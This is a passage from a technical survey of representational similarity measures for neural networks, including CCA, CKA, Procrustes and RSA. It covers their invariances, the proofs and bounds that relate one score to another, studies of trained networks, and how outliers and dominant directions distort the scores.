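The local and global scores differed only at extremely strict values of τ. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7 per cent of the local scores were above chance, compared with 40.2 per cent of the global scores. Using distances estimated from the local shape of the data instead of Euclidean distances gave a similar decline, with 3.2 and 3.0 per cent of the scores remaining at τ = 0.01. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text representations.

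## Which differences a measure should ignore

Some measures give networks A and B a perfect score and others give them a negative score, because measures differ in which differences between representations they ignore. Klabunde and colleagues say a measure should be invariant to exactly those changes that leave two representations equivalent, but researchers disagree about which changes those are.

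### Groups of transformations

Most proposals come from a short list of groups, each of which contains the one before it:

- *Permutations* reorder the units.
- *Orthogonal transformations* rotate or reflect the activations. They keep every distance and angle between inputs.
- *Invertible linear transformations* can also stretch the activations, so distances and angles change. The units still span the same set of patterns over the inputs.
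- *Affine transformations* also add a constant to each unit.

A measure that ignores rotations can also ignore isotropic scaling, translation (adding a constant to each neuron's activations), both or neither. Scaling multiplies all distances between activation vectors by the same factor and keeps the angles between them, while translation keeps the distances and changes the angles. For example, the plain Procrustes distance grows when the activations are scaled up, but the normalised version does not.

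A measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of individual units also ignores every invertible linear transformation. This is because, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, the singular value decomposition splits any invertible matrix into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation. Batch normalization rescales individual units, so a rotation-invariant score that it cannot change must also ignore every invertible linear transformation.

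The table lists which changes leave each score the same. "Centering" means that the measure ignores translation only because it subtracts the column means.

| Measure | Permutation | Rotation or reflection | Any invertible linear change | Isotropic scaling | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | centering |
| Regression, predicting X from Y | yes | yes | of Y only | yes | centering |
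| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same directions | yes | centering |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | yes | centering |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth tied to the median distance | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Procrustes, normalised | yes | yes | no | yes | centering |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Neighbour overlap, TSI and QSI, Euclidean distance | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
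| PWCCA | yes | no | no | yes | centering |
| RSA, correlation distance | yes | no | no | yes | only with column centering |
| Soft matching correlation | yes | no | no | yes | centering |

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes CCA, CKA and RSA as typically invariant to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling. This is true of CCA but incomplete, because CCA is invariant to all invertible linear transformations.

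The two rows for RSA differ because the correlation distance subtracts each response's mean across units, and a rotation changes that mean. Rotating A by 45 degrees leaves every Euclidean distance between inputs unchanged, but RSA with the correlation distance gives A and its rotated copy a score of −0.50. This example is extreme because with only two units, the correlation between two responses can only be 1 or −1, but the same effect occurs in wider layers.

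### The example networks under each measure

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and rotated A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent of variance | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 85 per cent of variance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from A | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Regression, predicting A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Procrustes cosine | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance, Pearson | −0.32 | −0.50 | 1 |
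| RSA, squared Euclidean distance, Spearman | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1 |
| RSA, correlation distance, Pearson | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Triplet similarity index | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Soft matching correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

A and B differ only in how strongly they weight each feature. This is a linear difference, so CCA and regression give them a perfect score. PWCCA and soft matching also do, although neither ignores linear changes in general. SVCCA gives a perfect score only if its threshold keeps both features. Procrustes and CKA penalize the difference, and CKA penalizes it more. The RSA, neighbour and triplet scores differ mainly in which distances they compare and whether they use the sizes of those distances or only their order.

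A and C share only f, so their scores depend mostly on how much weight each measure gives f, from little in CKA to 90 per cent in regression.

### The argument for ignoring linear changes

Raghu and colleagues wanted to compare layers that have no natural alignment, such as layers of networks with different designs, so they chose a method that does not give individual units special status. The usual justification is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear change. If the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, replacing the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W cancels the change, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. On this view, two representations related by such a change carry the same information in a form that the next layer can use equally well.

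The argument is about what the next layer could do once its weights are adjusted to compensate, and it leaves out the drawbacks of the adjustment. If a layer represents a feature at a thousandth of its former strength, the next layer needs weights a thousand times larger to recover it, and these also amplify any noise in that direction.

### The argument for ignoring only rotations

Kornblith and colleagues argue that linear invariance ignores too much. Part of their case is a theorem about wide layers. Suppose that X and Y are layers with p units each, that p is at least the number of inputs n, and that both matrices have rank n. Then any score s that is invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument gives s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. In outline:

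1. Add p − n rows to X that are linearly independent of its own rows and of one another. The result, X′, is an invertible p × p matrix. Build Y′ from Y in the same way.
2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is also invertible.
3. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y.
4. By invariance, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Centering lowers the highest possible rank to n − 1, but the same argument works because the other rows determine the last one. In the running example, f, g and h together span every centered pattern over four inputs. Mean CCA is therefore 1 for any two layers that each have three linearly independent centered units, even if one layer's activations are random numbers.

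The theorem matters most for convolutional layers. A layer with 32 by 32 positions and 64 channels has 65,536 units if each channel at each position counts as a unit, which is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural for a similarity score to need more examples than were used for training. But the theorem is not an objection to linear invariance when there are many more inputs than units, and treating positions as extra inputs often achieves this.

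Their argument from training applies at any width. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along high-variance directions, so a feature's scale affects what a network learns. Suppose a linear readout starts from zero weights and learns to output f + g, using half the mean squared error as its loss and a step size of 0.1. At each step, the remaining error in each feature shrinks by a factor of 1 minus 0.1 times the feature's variance. In A the factors are 0.1 for f and 0.9 for g, so after ten steps the readout gives almost exactly f + 0.65g, while a readout trained on B gives 0.65f + g. A readout trained on a rotated copy of A gives the same output at every step as one trained on A.

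With enough steps, all three readouts would reach f + g. They still differ when training stops early or when many solutions fit the data. Kornblith and colleagues add that networks trained from different random starts agree on distances between inputs, and that these distances are useful. For example, some image-generation methods use distances between a trained network's activations to judge how different two pictures look.

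A measure has better reason to ignore rotations. If the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, gradient descent on rotated activations produces the same distribution of outcomes. Rotations also include permutations, which any measure has to ignore when the order of a network's units is arbitrary.

### The argument for ignoring only the order of units

A rotation is harmless only where the next operation is linear. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) illustrates the linear case with two layers and no activation function. The second layer can reverse any rotation of the first, so a single unit could represent anything. This is no longer true when a nonlinearity is applied to each unit. For example, a rectified linear layer turns the sums (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the sums clockwise by 45 degrees first gives (0, −1.41),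 which the layer turns into (0, 0), and no later weights can recover the lost information.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the unit axes a *privileged basis* when something in the network's design, such as an activation function, makes them special. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with single units but does not guarantee that they will. If they do, a rotation-invariant measure ignores a real difference between networks. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that each axis has a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating these representations would destroy the meaning of the axes.

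Several experiments, including the rotation test of Khosla and Williams, suggest that unit axes are special in trained networks. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this more directly by replacing the usual activation functions with ones that favour a different set of axes. The activations then clustered around the new axes only. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between networks because changing the supposed cause changed the effect.

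The evidence for language models is more mixed. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, which has no unit-by-unit nonlinearity, so one would not expect its coordinates to be special. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) still reports that similar response patterns recur along single coordinates in independently trained models. One proposed explanation, which the paper leaves for future work, is that some coordinates receive most of their input from a few units inside the blocks and so respond like those units. The effect is subtler than in vision networks and the sensory areas of the brain, where the original axes are much closer to the best possible alignment.

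Yamins and Nayebi explain why exact linear maps between two networks at two adjacent layers force their units to match. A rectified linear unit has a kink where its input crosses zero, and an invertible linear map cannot remove that kink, so the kinks of the two networks must fall in the same places. If the task does not need every unit, their theorem still guarantees a match for at least m of the d units in a layer, where m is the smallest number of nonlinear units that the task requires. For example, if the task requires only 50 units in a layer of 500, the theorem guarantees that at least 50 match.

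A measure that ignores only permutations of units could rate two networks as different even when they fully share their important directions, because it matches single units. Raghu and colleagues found that such directions were spread over several units. Reporting this kind of measure alongside one that also ignores rotations shows whether two networks share single units or only the space that the units span.

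### Scores as comparisons of linear readouts

Another way to choose between invariances is to ask what a later layer could read out of each representation. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA and CCA both measure the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers, but with different penalties on the readouts.

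Take a target z, which assigns one number to each input, and look for the readout weights w that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG w, with G = aC + bI

where C = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the units. The first term rewards outputs that match the target. The setting a penalises strong outputs, and b penalises large weights. The best weights are w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/n, and the readout's output is K_X z, with K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n. Doing the same for Y gives K_Y z. The dot product of the two outputs, averaged over random targets, is tr(K_X K_Y).

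If only large weights are penalised (a = 0), K_X is proportional to the Gram matrix, and normalising the average gives linear CKA. If only large outputs are penalised (b = 0), K_X depends only on the subspace the units span, and for layers of equal width the normalised average is the mean squared canonical correlation.

In the running example, let the target be f + g. With a = 0 and b = 1, the readout from A gives 9f + g and the one from B f + 9g, because a weight of a given size adds more to the output when the feature is strong. The cosine similarity of these outputs is 18/82 ≈ 0.22, the same as CKA. With a = 1 and b = 0, both readouts give exactly f + g and the cosine is 1. The argument that the next layer can undo any linear change therefore depends on there being no penalty on large weights.

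The averages assume that the target's values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two nearly identical photographs are then as likely to receive opposite targets as similar targets, unlike in most real tasks. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula, tr(K_X K_z K_Y), where K_z describes how the targets covary across inputs. If the only target is f, the normalised score is 1 for A and B, and for A and C, because all three networks represent f. A low CKA score therefore does not mean that two layers differ in the information a particular task needs.

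*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* treats the readout interpretation as established for RSA, CKA and Procrustes. For Procrustes, though, the connection is a pair of bounds instead of an exact match. Scale both layers so that K_X and K_Y each have a trace of 1, and let P be the Procrustes distance, D² the average squared difference between readout outputs, and R the effective number of dimensions in which K_X and K_Y differ. Harvey and colleagues prove that

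P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

For A and B, P² is 0.8 and R is 2, so D² must lie between 0.32 and 1.28, and it equals 1.28. A small Procrustes distance guarantees a small readout difference, but when R is large, a small readout difference doesn't guarantee a small Procrustes distance. Two layers at the maximum Procrustes distance have D = 1.41 if R is 2 but only 0.2 if R is 100. A difference spread over many dimensions is hard to detect in an average over readouts.

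### What one score implies about another

Yamins and Nayebi proved that a CKA score near 1 forces Procrustes and regression scores to be high as well. The reason is that nearly proportional Gram matrices can only come from activations that nearly match after one rescaling and one rotation. Regression can use any linear map, including this one, so it does at least as well. Dividing their bound by the total variance of the layer being predicted, which must be at least as wide as the other, gives

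1 − R² ≤ √(2r(1 − CKA)/q)

Here R² is the fraction of variance that regression explains on the inputs tested, and r is the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices after rescaling. The effective number of dimensions in the predicted layer is q = (Σμ_j)²/Σμ_j², where the μ_j are the squared singular values, as before.

For example, the network with units 3f and h has a CKA of 0.988 with A. Here r is 2 and q is 1.22, so the bound guarantees that regression explains at least 80 per cent of the variance, and it actually explains 90 per cent. The bound is much weaker for a large layer dominated by a few directions. If r is 1,000 and q is 10, it guarantees nothing unless CKA exceeds 0.995. Yamins and Nayebi also derive a bound that shrinks faster for layers of fixed rank whose nonzero variances stay well above zero.

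No such guarantee holds in the other direction. Give network A the units rf and g, and network B the units f and rg, so that r now stands for the stretch that was 3 in the original example. Each layer predicts the other perfectly for every r above 0, and with suitable final weights both networks output f + g. Their CKA is

CKA = 2r²/(r⁴ + 1)

| Stretch r | Regression R² | Mean CCA | Procrustes cosine | Linear CKA |
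|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Yamins and Nayebi reach the same result without changing the size of any activation. They duplicate one unit M times in one network and the other unit M times in the second, and divide the outgoing weights among the copies so the output stays the same. CKA is then 2M/(M² + 1), which matches the formula above with M = r². Nine copies of a unit affect CKA as much as tripling its activations. This weakens the case for rotation-only invariance, because changes that don't affect the network's function can bring CKA close to 0.

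They fix this by removing redundant units, merging duplicates and scaling each remaining unit to the same length before computing CKA. This version of CKA is 1 if a linear map relates two networks exactly at adjacent layers and conditions like those of the unit-matching theorem hold. It gives A and B a score of 1, and A and C a score of 0.5. But scaling units individually makes the score depend on the axes again, so A and a copy of A rotated by 45 degrees score only 0.78.

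## What studies of trained networks have concluded from the scores

Since 2017, researchers have used similarity scores to study how networks learn, what makes them alike and how further training changes them. Most compare layers of trained networks on one set of inputs and look for a pattern in the scores, such as a trend with depth or training time. This pattern is only a correlation. An explanation for it is more convincing if a second method agrees or if the researchers test it by changing the networks.

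### The order in which layers settle

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to compare each layer at several points in training with the layers of the finished network. In two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the layers nearest the input reached their final form first and the others followed roughly in order, except at the very top. A recurrent language model showed the same order, and Morcos and colleagues confirmed it for recurrent networks in 2018.

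The structure of networks may partly explain this order, because a layer's activations depend on its own weights and on those of every layer below it. Changes can therefore accumulate from layer to layer, so the upper layers could look less settled even if the weights of all layers changed at the same rate.

Raghu and colleagues used their observation to design a training method that stops updating each layer after a share of training proportional to its position. The third of ten layers, for example, would stop after 30 per cent. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. Compared with the similarity scores, these results are better evidence that lower layers can do without the rest of training, but they do not rule out that upper layers could stop early too.

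Later studies using other methods also found that lower layers settle first. *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) builds a graph of related inputs for each layer and compares the graphs using CKA. Each time the learning rate dropped, the graphs jumped towards their final form, especially in the upper layers.

The evidence on how language models' layers change during training comes from Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training. *Layer by Layer* (2025) measured properties of each layer, such as how spread out the representations within a prompt are, instead of scoring pairs of layers. The earliest layers changed little after the initial phase, and the middle layers changed most. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes each layer by a dictionary of activations and compares dictionaries from different points in training.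 In three Pythia models, only the first two layers stabilised before training ended, both in the last third. Both studies found that the earliest layers settle first, but they did not both find that the remaining layers settle in order.

### Memorisation, width and accuracy

Morcos and colleagues asked whether networks that memorise their training data end up as similar to one another as networks that generalise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising the images. Both groups fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the memorising networks were not undertrained.

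The early layers were equally similar within the group trained on correct labels and within the memorising group. In the later layers, the networks with correct labels resembled one another much more than the memorising networks did. The memorising networks differed from one another as much as they differed from the other group. The output layers agreed closely within both groups on the training images, but on test images only the networks with correct labels agreed. Because the researchers chose the labels, this is good evidence that the labels caused the difference in similarity.

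Cosine and Euclidean distances between the activations did not show the difference, because they do not align the networks first. Unweighted CCA showed the broad pattern but, unlike PWCCA, did not show the generalising networks becoming more similar in the last two layers.

Morcos and colleagues also found that wider networks were more similar to one another. They trained five networks at each of several widths and compared 128 random filters from the final layer of each, so that layer size would not affect the score. The distance between networks had a correlation of −0.96 with their accuracy on test images. They computed this distance on training images and suggested that it might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set.

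Differences in width could explain that correlation, because the wider networks were both more similar and more accurate. Similarity could therefore track accuracy closely across widths even if it did not predict accuracy among networks of the same width.

Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the effect of width with CKA in 2019, using networks with 4 to 4,096 channels per layer. CKA approached 1 as width grew, and did so at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. Some of this rise could be due to chance, because scores for unrelated layers also rise with width. The fixed number of filters in the 2018 experiment guards against this, so the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone.

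Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of one design with various learning rates (the size of the training steps) and grouped them by the CCA distance between their eighth layers. The five resulting clusters almost perfectly matched five that earlier work had found by deleting units and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. The deletion test depends on how the network uses its units, so the similarity scores here corresponded to a difference in how the networks worked. The learning rate may have caused the differences in both the scores and the deletion results.

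### Depth, training data and random starts

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to study why making a network deeper can stop improving its accuracy. They took a small convolutional network and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.1 per cent for the original network, 95.0 at twice the depth, 93.2 at four times and 91.9 at eight times. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they had stopped refining the representation.

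To check, they trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, on the activations of each layer. In the shallower networks, probe accuracy rose steadily with depth. In the deepest one, it stopped improving less than halfway through. A probe measures how easily the class can be read from a layer's activations, rather than how similar two layers are, so its agreement with the similarity scores supports the finding. It doesn't show that the later layers were unnecessary, because the network's output still passed through them.

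Such confirmation matters even more for very large networks, because a few unusual inputs can produce blocks of similar layers in a CKA map. Kornblith and colleagues did not find this stagnation in residual networks, which add each block's output to its input. Activations after each addition resembled one another, but activations inside the blocks did not.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) compared ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The early layers were similar across the two datasets, but the later ones were not. Untrained networks scored much lower against trained ones, so the similarity in the early layers came from training.

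Studies have disagreed, depending on the measure used, about whether networks trained from different random initializations learn similar representations. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues found with SVCCA that such networks had similar first and last layers but differed in the middle. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found with CKA that the layers corresponded throughout, and that CKA matched each layer to its counterpart far better than the CCA-based measures did. Both results can be right, because the two measures weight directions in activation space differently.

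### Whether larger models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis rested partly on similarity scores that rose with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for chance, this trend weakened for CKA but not for neighbour overlap. The correction also lowered the correlation between scores and language ability from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but left it near 0.87 for CKNNA. Some of the representations had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, so even unrelated ones could get high scores before correction.

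Comparisons of video and language models showed a similar split. After correction, CKA showed no trend with model size. Neighbour overlap rose, but only for the larger video models, and the smaller ones agreed poorly with language models of any size.

The finding that larger models agree more about which inputs are related has now held up across several measures, including in the spanning-tree results of You and colleagues. The stronger claim that larger models converge on the same geometry has not held up across these measures.

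### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Training a language model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers written in advance, while reinforcement learning lets it produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting.

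Shenfeld and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the original on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using CKNNA. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56. They concluded that supervised training disturbs the model's representations and that this disturbance shows up as forgetting. Unrelated text was a good choice because it tests whether the change spread beyond the new task.

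However, the study uses a version of CKNNA that counts only shared neighbours in both the numerator and the denominator, so the score does not reflect how many pairs stopped being neighbours.

They also found that changes in a network's outputs predicted forgetting better than changes in its representations. They took a small network trained on images of digits and clothes, fine-tuned it on the digits, and measured the loss of accuracy on the clothes. The best predictor was the *KL divergence* on the new task, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in activations explained only 52 to 55 per cent. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71 per cent. The activation measures were plain distances, so these results do not test CKNNA.

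Shenfeld and colleagues then intervened on the outputs by constructing labels for the digit task that were completely correct but as close as possible to the original network's answers. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is evidence that a large shift in outputs leads to forgetting. The CKNNA scores are consistent with this explanation, but no comparable test supports them.

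*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller effect of reinforcement learning on representations. The paper studied *mid-training*, an extra stage in which a language model trains on high-quality text about subjects such as mathematics and science before reinforcement learning. Across three models and three kinds of input, CKA between each model's representations before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998.

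Despite this high CKA score, reinforcement learning raised results on a test of expert-level science questions by 17 to 28 points when mid-training had included science data. The improvement came either from changes too small to affect CKA much or from changes in how the models used representations they already had. CKA cannot distinguish these possibilities.

### A comparison with a noise control and an intervention

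In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted French and English language models to biomedical text. The usual method trains such models to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They found that it helped to temporarily train the models to predict the next word from the preceding ones, then return to the usual method. In the smaller French model, this detour raised the average score on eight tasks from 58.9 to 61.6 out of 100.

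One study used 1 − CKA to measure how far a model trained for a time by a different method had diverged from one trained in the usual way throughout. The divergence averaged about 0.565 over the layers, but two models trained in the usual way with different random seeds diverged by 0.497. Most of the average divergence could therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. The clear difference was in the lowest eight of the 22 layers, where the divergence was more than nine times what the seeds alone produced, and it remained after the model returned to the usual method.

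Touchent and de la Clergerie then tested whether these layers mattered by freezing them, or holding their weights fixed while the rest of the model trained. Freezing the lowest eight layers during next-word prediction reduced performance to that of the usual method. Freezing seven middle layers preserved the benefit, so the loss did not come merely from training fewer layers.

The CKA scores indicated where in the network the important changes occurred, and the freezing experiment confirmed that changes there were necessary. The experiment did not show that the change CKA measured was the useful one, because freezing a layer blocks every change to its weights. The noise estimate came from only one pair of random seeds.

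### Reasoning and interaction between language models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They tested 16 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Most comparisons used 14 of the models, giving 91 pairs. The mean CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the harder problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584.

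But hard and easy problems are different inputs, and the choice of inputs can change a score by more than this gap. Separate results for each subject only partly remove the concern. The gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for truthfulness and a negligible 0.007 for common sense. For mathematics it reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics has fewer ways to reach a correct answer, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result and that it needs its own test.

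One study split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. But elsewhere the paper reports a mean CKA of 0.917 for the deep layers, so the size of the drop must depend heavily on how the analysis groups and pairs layers.

Untrained models had a mean CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design, and that training makes models less similar. Kornblith and colleagues reported lower scores for untrained image classifiers in 2019, but they compared untrained networks with trained ones, so the two results do not conflict.

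Usama and Chang did intervene on the models' activations, but their test was narrow. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly. The probe then predicted whether another model would be correct with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5 per cent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models solved, and 5.5 per cent on the larger set of easy problems. They infer that the models share information about correctness without using it. But those directions may only track how hard a problem is, so removing them provides little evidence about the rest of the shared representation.

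Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, related the similarity of language models to how they behave together. They paired 23 models in all 276 possible combinations, including each model with itself, for four cooperative games and four creative tasks. In one game, one player guessed a secret word from the other's one-word hint. Correct guesses rose by about 66 per cent from the least similar pair to the most similar. In the creative tasks, more similar pairs produced fewer distinct responses, but quality showed no consistent trend.

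The CKA scores came from separate texts, not from the games, and the result held across four sets of texts and four versions of CKA. The statistical model allowed for some models being better players than others, and similarity remained a significant predictor with controls for differences in general ability. It also remained significant in a separate analysis that controlled for model size, model family, shared vocabulary and whether a model was playing itself.

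These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one measure or one set of inputs. They do not show that similar representations cause cooperation, because Potter and colleagues did not alter any model's representations to see whether its behaviour changed. The researchers suggest that CKA may reflect properties they could not measure, such as overlap in training data. In one game, where players guess a number close to two thirds of the average guess, similarity was no longer significant once they controlled for how differently the two models played. The association was strongest in the early layers, which they take as a sign that a shared grasp of word meanings matters most, but that explanation is also untested.

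## Outliers, dominant directions and small samples

Most of the findings above depend on similarity scores, usually CKA, between trained networks. A few unusual inputs, one dominant direction in the representations or too few inputs can largely determine such a score, even when it is computed correctly.

### Moving a few inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens to linear CKA when two layers are identical except that some inputs have shifted. They start from a centered representation matrix X and make a copy. In the copy, a fraction ρ of the inputs (the set S) stay in place, and all the others move a distance c in one common direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

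ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m_S‖²/M × √γ

where m_S is the mean activation vector of the inputs in S, and M is the mean squared length of all the activation vectors in X. The *participation ratio* γ is the effective number of dimensions that appeared in the bound of Yamins and Nayebi:

γ = (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i²

The λ_i are the variances along the principal components. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, γ is 10.

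The proof has four steps:

1. The shift adds c times a pattern m to one direction of the activations. After centering, m has one value for the moved inputs and another for the rest.
2. When c is large, this direction dominates the copy, so the copy's Gram matrix is nearly proportional to mmᵀ.
3. CKA then reduces to mᵀKm/(‖m‖² ‖K‖), where K is the original's Gram matrix. This depends only on how strongly the original layer already separated the moved inputs from the others.
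4. Because X is centered, the activations of the moved inputs add up to minus those of S, which gives the limit above.

To get the case of a single outlier, let S contain one input x. Moving every other input away from x has the same effect as moving x away from them, because centering removes the difference. With ρ = 1/n, the first factor is 1/(n − 1), so

CKA → 1/(n − 1) × ‖x‖²/M × √γ

With 10,000 inputs, an outlier whose original activation vector had average length, and a participation ratio of 25, the limit is 5/9,999 ≈ 0.0005, even though the two layers agree exactly on the other 9,999 inputs.

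The outlier has to move a long way for this to happen. If it moves in a direction that the layer does not otherwise use, CKA is approximately 1/√(1 + t²), with t = c²√γ/(nM). With the same numbers, a shift of 45 times the typical vector length lowers CKA to about 0.7, and a shift of 100 times lowers it to about 0.2. The Procrustes cosine is still about 0.7 after the larger shift, because it does not square the variances. If 100 inputs move together, a shift of 4.5 times the typical length lowers CKA to about 0.7.

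Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on two clouds of 10,000 points, drawn uniformly from two 1,000-dimensional unit cubes. They moved one cloud away from the other in a random direction. The arrangement within each cloud stayed the same, but linear CKA soon fell below 0.2. The theorem's limit for this arrangement is about 0.11. A shift of only 3.3 lowers CKA to roughly 0.75, even though two points in the same cloud are typically 13 apart. The shift has such a large effect because it moves every point in the cloud in the same direction, whereas the distances within a cloud are spread over 1,000 directions.

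CKA with a Gaussian kernel also fell, except at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, where it did not change. A kernel that narrow gives most pairs of layers a high score anyway. Islam and colleagues ran a similar test with two uniform clouds. CKA fell as the distance between the clouds grew, while neighbour-based measures, including their own, settled at a high value.

The second test used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Davari and colleagues took the activations of the layer before the output for 10,000 training images and fitted a linear classifier to them. They moved the activations of all the images in one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly dropped to 0, although the classifier still labelled over 90 per cent of the images correctly from either set of activations. Moving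 a single image's activations also lowered CKA, but they had to be moved much farther.

Davari and colleagues argue that such shifts can be irrelevant to a network, since the next layer ignores them if its weights are orthogonal to the shift. That is true, but the low score still reflects a real change in geometry, even though the change doesn't affect classification. CKA measures the agreement between readouts with a penalty on large weights, and such readouts would pick up the displaced class first. Davari and colleagues also acknowledge that some of these shifts may not occur in many applications.

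### Blocks in CKA maps

An outlier can also raise CKA. If two layers both place the same few inputs far from the rest, the same pattern dominates both Gram matrices, and CKA approaches 1 however differently the layers represent the other inputs.

This happens in real networks. A *CKA map* is a grid of scores between all pairs of layers in one network. In very wide or deep networks, the map often contains a large block where many consecutive layers all score close to 1 with one another. These scores may not mean that the layers are redundant. The layers in a block are very unlike the corresponding layers of a network trained from a different random start, which suggests that the block doesn't reflect something general about the task.

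Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) explained both facts in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. In the layers of a block, the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, so CKA is close to the squared overlap between the first components of the two layers. Most test images had small values on this component, but a few images, the same ones throughout the block, had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images had blue backgrounds for one network trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds for another network of the same design.

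Nguyen and colleagues then removed the most dominant images and recomputed the maps. Without the top 10 per cent, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run removing 1 per cent was enough. They also tested solid-colour images. Solid blue, but not solid white, strongly activated the network that favoured blue backgrounds. The other network showed the opposite pattern.

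Randomly altering the colours of the training images made the blocks fainter. Penalising any layer whose first principal component explained more than 20 per cent of the variance removed them without reducing accuracy, so whatever the blocks reflect was not necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues saw small gains in accuracy but are cautious about attributing them to the removal of the blocks, because the changes to training could have had other effects.

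A block therefore means that a run of layers responds strongly to the same few images. It is weak evidence about how those layers treat the other 90 per cent or more of the images. The blocks were visible from early in training, but the images responsible for them kept changing until much later, so two maps that look alike can describe different representations. When Islam and colleagues compared the layers of a ResNet-50 using nearest-neighbour kernels, the block structure mostly faded, as expected if a few distant inputs caused it.

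### One strong direction

Even without outliers, a single direction can dominate the score. Suppose that two layers share one direction with a variance of 30, and that each also has 50 directions of its own with a variance of 1. There are enough inputs that unshared directions are uncorrelated. The total variance in each layer is 80, and the scores are:

- Linear CKA squares the variances. The shared part is 30² = 900 out of 900 + 50 = 950, so the score is 0.95.
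- The Procrustes cosine uses the variances themselves, so it is 30/80 = 0.375. Regression also explains 37.5 per cent of the variance.
- Mean CCA counts directions. One of 51 matches, so it is 0.02.

In the reverse case, the layers share the 50 weak directions, and each has a strong direction of its own.

| Measure | Only the strong direction shared | Only the 50 weak directions shared |
|---|---|---|
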